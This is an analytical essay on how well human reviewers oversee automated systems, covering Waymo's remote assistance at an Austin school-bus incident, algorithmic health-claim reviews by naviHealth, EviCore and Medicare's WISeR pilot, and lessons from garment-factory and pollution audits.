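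All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. The findings are preliminary.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, while three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

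The Waymo car's software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped correctly, and in this case human oversight led it to proceed illegally. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor view of the stop arms or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the signals were off.

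Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, so a missing licence and a slow connection both seem unlikely, and the incident is not evidence against sending the work abroad.

The East Oltorf Street case is stronger evidence about the companies' assurance. McNamara promises in the letter that the car will refuse a path that is unsafe under current conditions. The software can check a path against its sensors, and on East Oltorf Street the way ahead may well have been clear. An answer to a factual question is much harder for the software to check, because it sends such questions when its own reading is in doubt.

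For example, suppose the software estimates an 80% chance that the bus is loading, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If the agent answers "No", that estimate falls to about 7.5%. If the car moves whenever the bus is probably not loading, it will move. Under that rule, the software would overrule the agent only if it was already more than 98% sure that the bus was loading, and then it would have little reason to send the question.

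A car can protect the children without being that sure. Waymo could program it to stay put unless the chance that the bus is loading is below 1%. At 7.5%, the car would wait or send the question to a second agent. A second "No" would lower the chance to about 0.2% if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but would add little if both agents were looking at the same misleading picture. Waiting for the bus to leave would be safer still, and the delay would matter very little if the car were empty.

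Federal regulators had been examining how Waymo's cars behave around school buses since October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software, but the Austin school district reported further incidents on 12 and 14 January. An agent who answers one question and moves on to another car is poorly placed to notice a pattern like this. The school district could see it because it collected incidents from its own buses, which have cameras to catch drivers who ignore the stop arms.

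A final report may take a while, since Koopman expected the investigation to take 12 to 24 months when it opened (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### Who employed the agent?

The NTSB does not name the employer of the agent who answered "No". The parties to its investigation are Waymo and the school district. In its account of the Santa Monica crash, the NTSB calls the person in Novi "a Waymo remote assistance agent", which could describe an employee or a contractor.

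Job advertisements suggest that a vendor may be involved. In September 2025, four months before the incident, TaskUs' *Autonomous Vehicle Support Specialist* (2025) sought people in Novi for a "fleet response" team that guides driverless cars in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. Waymo used the name "fleet response" for remote assistance in 2024. TaskUs, the outsourcing firm that also sells fraud review to banks, says in *Powering Driverless Cars to Navigate Roads Safely* that it built and manages a remote assistance team for a leading robotaxi company.

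TaskUs does not name the client in any of this, and some details don't fit Waymo. In its own posting from May 2026, TaskUs asks for three years of driving experience, while McNamara writes that Waymo wants at least five years with a clean record. TaskUs also tells applicants that they will monitor the cars' behaviour and intervene when necessary, which McNamara says Waymo's agents don't do. Recruiters may have described the job loosely. The advertisements make it plausible that the agent worked for TaskUs, but they don't establish it.

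A vendor may also handle the emergency work. In another advertisement for Novi, TaskUs offers an *Autonomous Vehicle Emergency Response Specialist* at least $30 an hour and prefers applicants who have answered 911 calls. If the client is Waymo, some of the people who deal with its crashes work in the United States but are employed by a vendor.

Even if TaskUs did employ the agent, one wrong answer wouldn't show that outsourcing caused the mistake, since a Waymo employee can misread a picture too. Waymo could test whether outsourcing matters quite easily. It already trains agents on recordings of real events, so it could show the same recording of the school bus to its own staff and to vendors' staff in each country, and compare their answers.

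### Rules for drivers, fewer for assistants

Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office also promised a bill setting standards for where assistants work, how they qualify, how long signals may take and what companies must report.

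California has gone further with Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2028. Companies will have to use remote drivers who are in the United States and hold American licences, according to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA).

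An earlier version of the bill would have required both remote assistants and remote drivers to hold a California licence. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the two jobs are vastly different. The bill still had requirements for remote assistants on 1 July, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), but summaries of the final version mention the location and licence rules only for remote drivers. Waymo's agents in the Philippines would appear to fall outside those rules if Waymo is right that they only give advice, but they might not if Koopman is right that supplying a fact is driving.

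The law also requires companies to give emergency officials a way to have a car shut down or moved remotely, and to send a technician when officials ask for one. A company whose car blocks an emergency vehicle for more than 30 minutes after such a request can be fined up to $10,000. Cortese's office cites a case from August 2025, when a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City and a highway patrol officer needed about half an hour to get into it and move it.

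The trucking company Bot Auto has said that its remote assistants, all in the United States, can help shut a truck down when an officer directs them to, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. They can also switch on the truck's hazard lights.

### Robots and cameras in shops

Remote workers in other industries can have more direct control than a Waymo agent. In 2025, the news site Rest of World described workers in Manila who remotely monitor robots that restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores. They work for Astro Robotics, a contractor, while a Tokyo company, Telexistence, makes the robots. If a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and takes control of the robot to pick the can up.

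The worker can see the fault and fix it on the spot, which a Waymo agent often can't. It also helps that a dropped can is far less urgent than a car in traffic. But taking over the arm only overrides the robot. If it drops the same kind of can every night, it needs new software or a new gripper from the developer.

In *The problem with annotation* (2023), Clément Le Ludec, Maxime Cornet and Antonio Casilli studied French companies that outsource AI work to Madagascar. Some of the workers there watched camera footage from French shops that had bought the service as AI surveillance, and raised an alert when they suspected a theft.

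These workers see the shop floor and can send an alert, but only someone in the shop can act on it. They largely make the judgement themselves rather than correct a machine's. A shop manager who believes that software sent the alert has no reason to ask what the worker saw. If the worker has second thoughts about a customer, there may be no way to tell the manager.

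## Do contracted reviewers of health claims overrule the algorithm?

A doctor who reviews health claims for a vendor has clear formal authority over each case and can approve a treatment that the software suggests refusing. How often doctors do this is harder to find out, because most published figures are for denials, not disagreements with the software.

*Prior authorisation* requires a doctor to get an insurer's approval before the insurer will cover a treatment. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), it is meant to prevent unnecessary care but can also delay or block care that patients need. American insurers often hire another firm to handle the requests, and that firm may supply both the software and the clinicians who check its output. The insurer is then the deployer, and the hired firm is both the vendor and the developer.

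In this arrangement, the reviewer works for the software's developer, which has a contract with the insurer. Unlike the bank's night reviewer, she can ask a colleague how the software works. But if she overrules it, she is rejecting the output of her own employer's product.

### Four hours either way

NaviHealth manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients and estimates how long the patient will need care, according to a legal complaint summarised by The Hospitalist.

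In 2023, Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, described the case of a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. NaviHealth's algorithm predicted that she would stay 16.6 days. Two days before payment was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited that prediction and asserted that Walter had recovered too well to meet Medicare's criteria.

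According to documents STAT obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days, and narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed it risked discipline or dismissal, according to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database. A case manager named Lynch said naviHealth fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

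For a stay of 16.6 days, 3% is about twelve hours and 1% is about four hours. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* calls the 1% an overall target, so case managers may have had more leeway with any one patient. Suppose a case manager has twenty patients, each predicted to stay 16.6 days, for a total of 332 days. The target allows about three more days across the whole group. If one patient needs an extra week, the case manager has to shorten the other patients' stays by about four days in total.

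naviHealth's physician reviewers had the authority to disagree with the algorithm's prediction. But when case managers argued that a patient needed more time, the physicians deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

UnitedHealth Group, which bought naviHealth in 2020, said the algorithm was only a guide, and naviHealth said it did not use the model to make coverage decisions. That may be formally true if a physician signs each denial, but it is hard to reconcile with firing people for departing from the algorithm's predictions. STAT's evidence shows strong pressure to agree with the algorithm, but not how many patients lost care they needed. Comparing lengths of stay before and after the target narrowed would help. If stays moved closer to the predictions while the mix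 of patients and the algorithm stayed the same, the target was probably responsible.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let those for breach of contract and good faith proceed. The judge did not decide whether the algorithm had replaced the physicians' judgement.

### More denials, for several possible reasons

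*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Together they insured 60% of people in Medicare Advantage, according to LeadingAge's *Senate Report on MA Plans Reveals Troubling Data*. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold, according to testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) that quotes the report. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose each year as it automated its reviews, according to Axios (2024).

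These figures are often cited alongside STAT's, but the subcommittee counted refusals to admit patients to a facility, while nH Predict's estimate bears most directly on when a stay should end. Much of the rise also came before 2022, the year of the earliest target that STAT documented.

The insurers may also have wanted more denials. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) says documents showed insurers looking for ways to deny a growing share of this expensive care. Reviewers with such instructions could deny more requests without deferring to any algorithm. The subcommittee adds that UnitedHealthcare and other large insurers say they have since made prior authorisation less burdensome.

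### EviCore's dial

Software can also increase denials without recommending any. In October 2024, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum investigated EviCore, a company owned by the insurer Cigna that reviews requests for insurers covering about 100 million people. EviCore's algorithm estimates the chance that a request will be approved. Requests that score above a threshold are approved automatically, and the rest go to a clinician. EviCore can move this threshold, which some insiders call "the dial".

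Suppose EviCore receives 1,000 requests. Reviewers deny 30% of those that score below 75%, and 10% of those that score between 75% and 95%.

| | Threshold at 75% | Threshold at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals | 800 | 500 |
| Requests sent to a reviewer | 200 | 500 |
| Denials | 60 | 90 |
| Share of reviewed requests that end in denial | 30% | 18% |

Sending more requests to human reviewers increases denials by half, although no reviewer has become stricter. The reviewers even look more lenient, because they now approve 82% of the requests they see instead of 70%. Each additional review gives a reviewer the chance to deny a request that the software would have approved, so more human review does not always protect patients.

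Some of EviCore's contracts pay it more when it saves the insurer more. A reviewer decides the outcome of each file she receives, but the company controls the rule that determines which files she reviews. It can therefore increase its income by sending her more files, even if she judges every one fairly.

In its defence, EviCore says it uses current medical evidence to steer patients towards care they need and away from care they don't. In *Reimagining Prior Authorization*, its chief medical officer, Gratias (2022), cited the ever-increasing pace of change in medicine as a reason for prior authorisation. A family doctor can't follow every new scan and treatment, and a specialist at a vendor may well know more about some of them. This would justify sending difficult requests to a specialist, but it is a weaker reason to pay the specialist's employer according to how much it saves.

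### How Medicare pays for a denial

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. That changed on 1 January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers thirteen services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulator implants and skin substitutes, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A different firm handles each state. Courthouse News lists the firms as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter.

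Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the firm's software and clinicians check each request against Medicare's existing criteria, normally within three days, or two if a delay would endanger the patient. The firm can deny a request for failing those criteria only after a clinician has conducted a medical review. The doctor can resubmit a denied request as often as she likes and ask to speak to a reviewer with relevant expertise. She can also perform the procedure anyway, wait for Medicare to refuse the claim, and appeal. A doctor who skips prior authorisation has her claim reviewed after treatment but before payment.

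The firm earns a share of the money that Medicare doesn't spend. Suppose a procedure usually costs Medicare $10,000 in a given area, and Medicare's regular contractors refused 8% of claims for it in 2025. CMS subtracts that 8%, because Medicare would have saved it anyway, and pays the firm 25% of the remaining $9,200. The firm earns $2,300 for a denial that isn't overturned and nothing for an approval. According to a legal opinion from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in the Congressional Record (2026), CMS pays the regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they have no such stake.

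CMS adjusts the payment for quality, including accuracy and speed. A firm that scores at least 85% gets the full amount, while one that scores below 60% loses a tenth. The lower-scoring firm could make up the loss by issuing one more denial for every nine. But CMS can withhold payment altogether or remove a firm from the pilot, which is a much stronger threat.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* gives firms two more reasons to avoid wrong denials. A firm loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, and it bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. The strength of these incentives depends on the price of the procedure.

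Suppose a firm wrongly denies 100 requests, and doctors get 70 of those denials reversed. The firm spends $100 on each extra review, or $7,000, and keeps the payment for the other 30. If the procedure costs $10,000, those payments come to $69,000, so the firm gains $62,000 from the wrong denials. If it is a $300 injection, they come to only $2,070, and the firm loses money. On these invented figures, the safeguard works only for the injection.

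How much the firm's share matters to the clinician depends on how the firm pays and rates her. She may have little reason to care about it if she gets a flat salary and nobody counts her approvals, but she will care a great deal if she has a target like naviHealth's.

### WISeR's first year

The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS for records about WISeR and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. The records show that two firms denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix, which covers Washington, denied more requests than it approved.

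These numbers don't show that clinicians rubber-stamped the denials. Twenty thousand denials in three months are about 320 per working day, which ten full-time clinicians could review at fifteen minutes per denial. It would help to know how many clinicians the two firms employed and how long each review lasted.

The evidence that the process around the clinicians failed is stronger. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to four of the six firms between January and March. In February, Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. CMS had learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters. It told Virtix that some of the firm's letters were blank or incomplete and that its pattern of denials raised questions. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter said its technical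 problems had not affected clinical review.

A denial letter that gives no reason makes a wrong denial much harder to correct, because the doctor can resubmit as often as she likes but doesn't know what to change. If she gives up, the firm keeps its payment.

In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, because CMS would not delay the launch. If it did, its clinicians had no denials to review during that time, and a high approval rate in Ohio would not show how independent they were.

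Delays were common elsewhere. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. According to Sen. Cantwell's office, the University of Washington's medical system reported in April that approvals took 15 to 20 days, up from one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones before WISeR. These figures come from the pilot's difficult first months, and the hospital system has reasons to dislike the pilot, but CMS's own letters also describe backlogs.

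Federal health officials say prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients have called Medicare’s WISeR trial "horrendous", according to Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues used a database of more than 300 million patient records to compare the six trial states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% in the first six months, and the other services WISeR covers fell by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The drop in injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

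Some of the missing procedures were probably denied, and doctors may never have requested others. The researchers could not tell whether patients had needed the missing procedures. The effect may have shrunk because doctors learned what to write on the form, in which case the later approvals may not reflect any change in who needs treatment.

Congress may still end the pilot. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. A House committee had approved a ban on federal spending for WISeR, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026. The pilot could also expand, since a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained discusses adding cancer treatment, MRI scans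 and air ambulances.

### What a 2% override rate could mean

Suppose a firm's software recommends denying 1,000 requests, and the clinicians correctly approve 20 of them anyway. This 2% override rate has at least three possible explanations. The software may be accurate, so there is little to overrule. Targets, time pressure or missing information may keep the clinicians from overruling it more often. Or the software may have recommended denial mostly in easy cases, such as requests for a procedure that Medicare plainly doesn't cover for the patient's condition.

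Further figures can distinguish between these explanations. In a *blind re-review*, independent doctors decide the same cases again without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The table is based on the assumption that these doctors decide every case correctly.

| | Accurate software | Constrained clinicians | Easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
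| Successful appeals | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong denials found by blind re-review | 10 of 980 | 280 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Software's mistakes that clinicians caught | 20 of 30 | 20 of 300 | 20 of 30 |
| Cases that the independent doctors found difficult | 400 | 400 | 60 |

The success rate of appeals doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because the patients with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal. Eight out of ten appeals could succeed whether 10 denials were wrong or 280. In Medicare Advantage, 80.7% of appeals succeed, according to AcademyHealth (2026), which comments that either the first reviews or the appeals must be wrong remarkably often. But some appeals may succeed because they include a document the first reviewer never saw.

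A 2026 Inspector General's report cited by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) found that 95% of appeals for post-acute care succeeded. But few patients appeal; the lawsuit against UnitedHealth put the share at 0.2%. If both figures applied to the same 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 19, and the other 9,980 would not be reviewed again.

Blind re-review can quickly distinguish constrained clinicians from unconstrained ones. Independent doctors who rechecked 200 of the 980 denials would expect to find about 57 mistakes if the clinicians were constrained and about two if they were not. Disagreement among the doctors would make the difference less clear, but a gap that large would still be detectable even if they disagreed fairly often.

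The independent doctors should do the review twice, first with only the file that the clinician had and then with the patient's full record. Suppose they find 200 of the 280 mistakes from the file alone. In those cases the clinician had the information she needed, but something else stopped her from using it, such as a target, a lack of time or too much trust in the software. They find the other 80 only with the full record, so in those cases she lacked the knowledge to overrule the software, and more authority would not have helped her.

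A low override rate can mean that the software is accurate or that most of its cases are easy, and telling which requires looking at the difficult requests separately. If all 30 mistakes were in difficult cases, the accurate software was wrong in 7.5% of its 400 difficult requests, while the software with the easy cases was wrong in 50% of its 60, no better than a coin toss. A firm that saw only the 2% override rate might decide it could safely do without the clinicians, and then use the software for harder procedures.

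The mix of cases can also change during the pilot. Since July 2026, WISeR firms have been exempting doctors who made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. As these doctors leave the review process, a larger share of the remaining requests will deserve denial. The denial rate could then rise even if neither the software nor the clinicians become stricter, so comparisons over time should also exclude the requests these doctors made before they were exempted.

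CMS says it will regularly audit the firms' decisions against Medicare's criteria. It could turn some of these audits into blind re-reviews by hiding the firm's decision from the auditors. It would also need each firm to record what the software recommended before the clinician opened the file, because nobody can count the overrides without that record.

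## What do supply-chain audits see below the first supplier?

CMS can audit the six WISeR firms because it chose them and deals with each one directly. A bank would find it harder to audit the agency that supplies its night reviewers, because the bank's only contract is with the vendor. Clothing brands have struggled with the same problem for decades. They buy from factories they don't own, some of those factories subcontract the work, and the brands pay auditors to find out what happens inside.

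### How a buyer audits a factory

An audit usually checks a supplier against a code of conduct that the buyer has made a condition of the contract. Many buyers hire an outside firm to do this. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied the records of one of the world's largest auditing firms. The buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and whether the buyer or the factory would pay. The auditing firm then picked the auditors, mostly by language and availability. Unless the visit was a surprise, the factory had several weeks to prepare.

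On site, the auditors work through yes-or-no questions on child labour, forced labour, working hours, wages, discipline, and health and safety. The safety questions cover things like locked exits, missing emergency lights and whether workers have had evacuation training. The auditors also talk to workers, and the firm's courses teach auditors to spot doctored payrolls. A follow-up audit tends to cover only the areas where the last one found problems.

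These audits take place at addresses the buyer already has. If a supplier moves an order without telling the buyer, the auditors inspect the wrong building. After a fire killed more than 100 workers at Tazreen Fashions in Bangladesh in 2012, Walmart and Sears said other suppliers had sent production there without their authorisation, according to SOMO's *Hidden subcontracting in the garment industry*.

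### Where the orders went

Companies rarely count the work that suppliers subcontract without permission, but *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) uses the records of one that did, a middleman in Asia that places retailers' orders with factories. The company kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection. Suppliers could subcontract an order if they told the buyer, but in practice they told the buyer only when the subcontractor was on the list.

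After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,129 people, one division of the middleman began to record every order that went to an unlisted factory. Between October 2013 and May 2014, the division handled 32,477 orders from 30 buyers at 226 factories. Suppliers had subcontracted 36.4% of these orders without authorisation.

The middleman's employees already checked the quality of each order during production. If a supplier had moved an order to a subcontractor, it told them where, and they inspected the clothes there. They therefore went into unlisted factories, while the middleman's building inspectors visited only listed ones. People on the buyer's side knew where the work was done, but recording it was not part of their job until after Rana Plaza.

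Most factories behaved consistently. Of the 226, 128 never moved an order without permission, 26 moved every order and 72 moved some. Caro and colleagues then estimated how features of an order changed the chance that the supplier would move it:

| Feature of the order | Change in the chance of unauthorised subcontracting |
|---|---|
| The factory moved its previous order too | Up 31 percentage points |
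| The price is 25% below what the factory usually gets | Up about 3 points |
| The buyer allows 30 more days for delivery | Up about 3 points |
| The buyer is a major brand | Down 8 points |
| The factory rarely makes this type of garment | No clear change |

The effect of delivery time is surprising, because one would expect factories to subcontract rush jobs. Caro and colleagues suggest that orders with long deadlines are mostly for basic garments, which small informal workshops can sew. The effect of the previous order may come from overload, since a factory with too much work today will probably have too much tomorrow, or from factories subcontracting several similar orders together. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

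Suppliers in Bangladesh moved 0.15% of their orders without permission, compared with 48% in China. Bangladesh was under intense scrutiny at the time, and many global retailers had just signed a binding agreement on factory safety there. That may explain the difference, but the study did not test it.

A simple model that used each factory's record and the details of the order correctly predicted whether the supplier would keep the order in 82% to 85% of later cases. Always guessing that the supplier would keep it would have been right 48% to 62% of the time. A buyer with similar records could hardly claim ignorance. However, the figures come from one middleman that mostly served lesser-known North American brands, and an unlisted factory isn't necessarily dangerous.

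The bank's vendor has similar reasons to subcontract work when its fee is low and it can't staff the night shift. If the vendor behaves like clothing suppliers, the best clue is whether it has subcontracted before. The bank could also ask the vendor's quality analysts, who check the night shift's decisions and probably know who makes them.

### What the auditors wrote down

Even when auditors visit the right factory, the result depends partly on who carries out the audit. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

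| Difference between audits | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team had both men and women, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | About one more per audit |
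| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

Returning auditors may look where they looked last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. Auditors told the researchers that female workers, who are the majority in many factories, speak more openly to women. The researchers could not establish which of these explanations is right.

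Even combined, the effects are modest. If they multiply, as the statistical model assumes, an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, would record about 17% fewer violations than a new, mixed-gender team paid by the buyer, or about one fewer per visit. The missed violation could be as minor as an unmarked aisle or as serious as a locked exit.

These figures also count only the violations auditors recorded, which may differ from the violations that existed. On average, auditors recorded nearly one violation fewer at a factory's second audit than at its first, and 1.3 fewer at its third than at its second. Factories may have fixed their problems, or their managers may have learned what auditors look for.

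Short and colleagues found that buyers choose an auditing firm carefully but mostly let the firm choose the individual auditors. Since specific training made a difference and a graduate degree did not, a company commissioning an audit of its moderation vendor should ask what the auditors have learned to look for. An auditor trained to find falsified payroll records may not think to ask what happened to the last ten warnings that moderators raised.

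### Changing who pays the auditor

Short and colleagues had no independent measure of conditions in the factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that had such a measure, because the audits covered pollution, which a second team can measure again. Under the existing rules, each industrial plant chose and paid the private auditor who reported on its emissions. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, while the true figures were typically higher.

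The experiment changed three things for one group of plants and left the usual system in place for the rest:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received their fee from a central fund, so a plant could not withhold it.
- Other inspectors did *back-checks*, which means that they measured some of the same emissions again and compared the results.

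Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely reported far fewer plants as meeting the standard. The plants also cut their emissions, which matters most because better reports would do little for people living nearby if the plants had kept polluting as much. The plants got all three changes together, so the comparison with the usual system shows that the package worked but not how much each change contributed.

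The effect of payment looks much larger in Gujarat than the 8% in the factory audits, probably partly because the Gujarat plants chose their auditors as well as paying them. In the factory audits, the buyer usually ordered the audit and the auditing firm chose the individual auditors, so a supplier that paid still had little influence over them.

Back-checks don't need to be frequent if false reports are common. If inspectors re-measure one report in five and an auditor falsifies ten, they have an 89% chance of re-measuring at least one of the ten. Outsourced fraud review is harder to check because real frauds are rare, so a small random recheck seldom finds a careless mistake. A bank would learn more by rechecking a sample with many difficult cases.

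At present, the vendor pays its own analysts to check its reviewers. The bank could also copy the rest of the package by paying a separate firm to do the checks and pick the reviewers at random.

### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits. The factory had received a certificate on 20 August under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. According to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*, the certificate meant that the factory met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages.

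The audit also involved a chain of organisations. Social Accountability International, a non-profit organisation in New York, is responsible for the standard. Its *Q & A* (2012) explains that a related agency, SAAS, oversees the firms that issue certificates. RINA, an Italian firm, issued this factory's certificate. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, a subcontractor of RINA carried out the audit. Two inspectors visited the factory, and everyone above them relied on what they reported.

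RINA has defended the audit, saying that the factory met the standard when the inspectors came, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards show substantially different conditions. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors visited. Both accounts could be true if the inspectors accurately described a factory that managers had prepared for their visit.

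Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, writes that SA8000 certification follows an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. Such an audit can show that a factory has an evacuation plan, but not that a door will be open two months later or that several hundred people can get through it. An unannounced drill in the middle of a shift would come much closer to showing that.

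The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had ordered audits too. In a statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says an independent firm audited the factory four times, until no fire-safety findings were left. The last audit was in December 2011. KiK says it then placed its orders in good faith.

A Business & Human Rights Resource Centre article, published eight years after the fire, argues that the certificate left neither the owners nor KiK with an incentive to make the factory safer. That goes too far for the owners, who still had a strong incentive to protect their factory from fire. The argument is more convincing for KiK, because it already had the reassurance it had paid for.

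People still dispute the cause of the fire. Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* quotes a local business leader who blames sabotage and a labour campaigner who says the factory had sealed its exits and windows. The factory needed working exits whatever started the fire. SAAS later revised the standard, especially on fire safety.

### The audit of Waymo's remote assistants

AI companies have begun to commission such audits. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. Waymo says it was the first self-driving company to complete such an audit.

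TÜV SÜD compared the programme with a "best practice" from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. The document defines remote assistance as giving a car information or advice, but not driving it, and offers guidance on training and responding to events. Aurora, the driverless truck company, belongs to the consortium and led the work on these definitions, according to Interiano. Companies that use remote assistants therefore helped write the standard for that work. They know the work better than most outsiders, but they also have an interest in where the line between advice and driving falls.

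The auditors reviewed Waymo's training and how it applies its policies, and spent several days at a site watching agents work. In his letter to Senator Markey, McNamara adds that they looked at cybersecurity and whether the agents were assisting or driving. They concluded that Waymo followed the best practice. Their conclusion does not settle Koopman's objection, because he disputes the definition they applied.

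In its announcement, Waymo gives the audit's conclusion but little of the evidence. It does not report how many of the agents' answers the auditors checked or how many were right. It also does not name the site or its workers' employer, although vendors supervise about half of Waymo's agents. When Markey asked for details of any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to, Waymo treated the answer as confidential.

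The auditors presumably saw agents intervene in the ordinary way, by answering real requests from cars. According to McNamara, Waymo itself tests agents before they may handle each type of request, and some of its skills assessments replay recordings of real events. But neither his letter nor Waymo's announcement mentions auditors giving agents cases with known answers, or watching an agent try to report a fault that no car had asked about. McNamara also writes that Waymo checks, with every new version of its software, that the car will refuse an unsafe path from an agent. This is a sensible precaution and shows that the car can overrule the agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent can overrule the car.

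Two events soon strained the programme. The first was the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in a blackout they may first send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., well below the 1,500 stalled cars that Senator Cortese's office reported. The second was the school bus incident in Austin on 12 January.

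Neither event shows that TÜV SÜD did its work badly. A company can follow the best practice for training its agents exactly and still have an agent who wrongly answers "No". Auditors who spend a few ordinary days at a site will learn little about a day when hundreds of cars send the same question, unless they simulate such a day.

### Fairwork and Sama

Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, assesses the employers of data workers. It scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama, the vendor whose Nairobi annotators labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses, invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023. Sama began with no points and reached five after making or promising 24 changes. In a follow-up, Fairwork (2025) could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of those changes. This time Fairwork gave points only for what it could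 verify, and the score fell to three.

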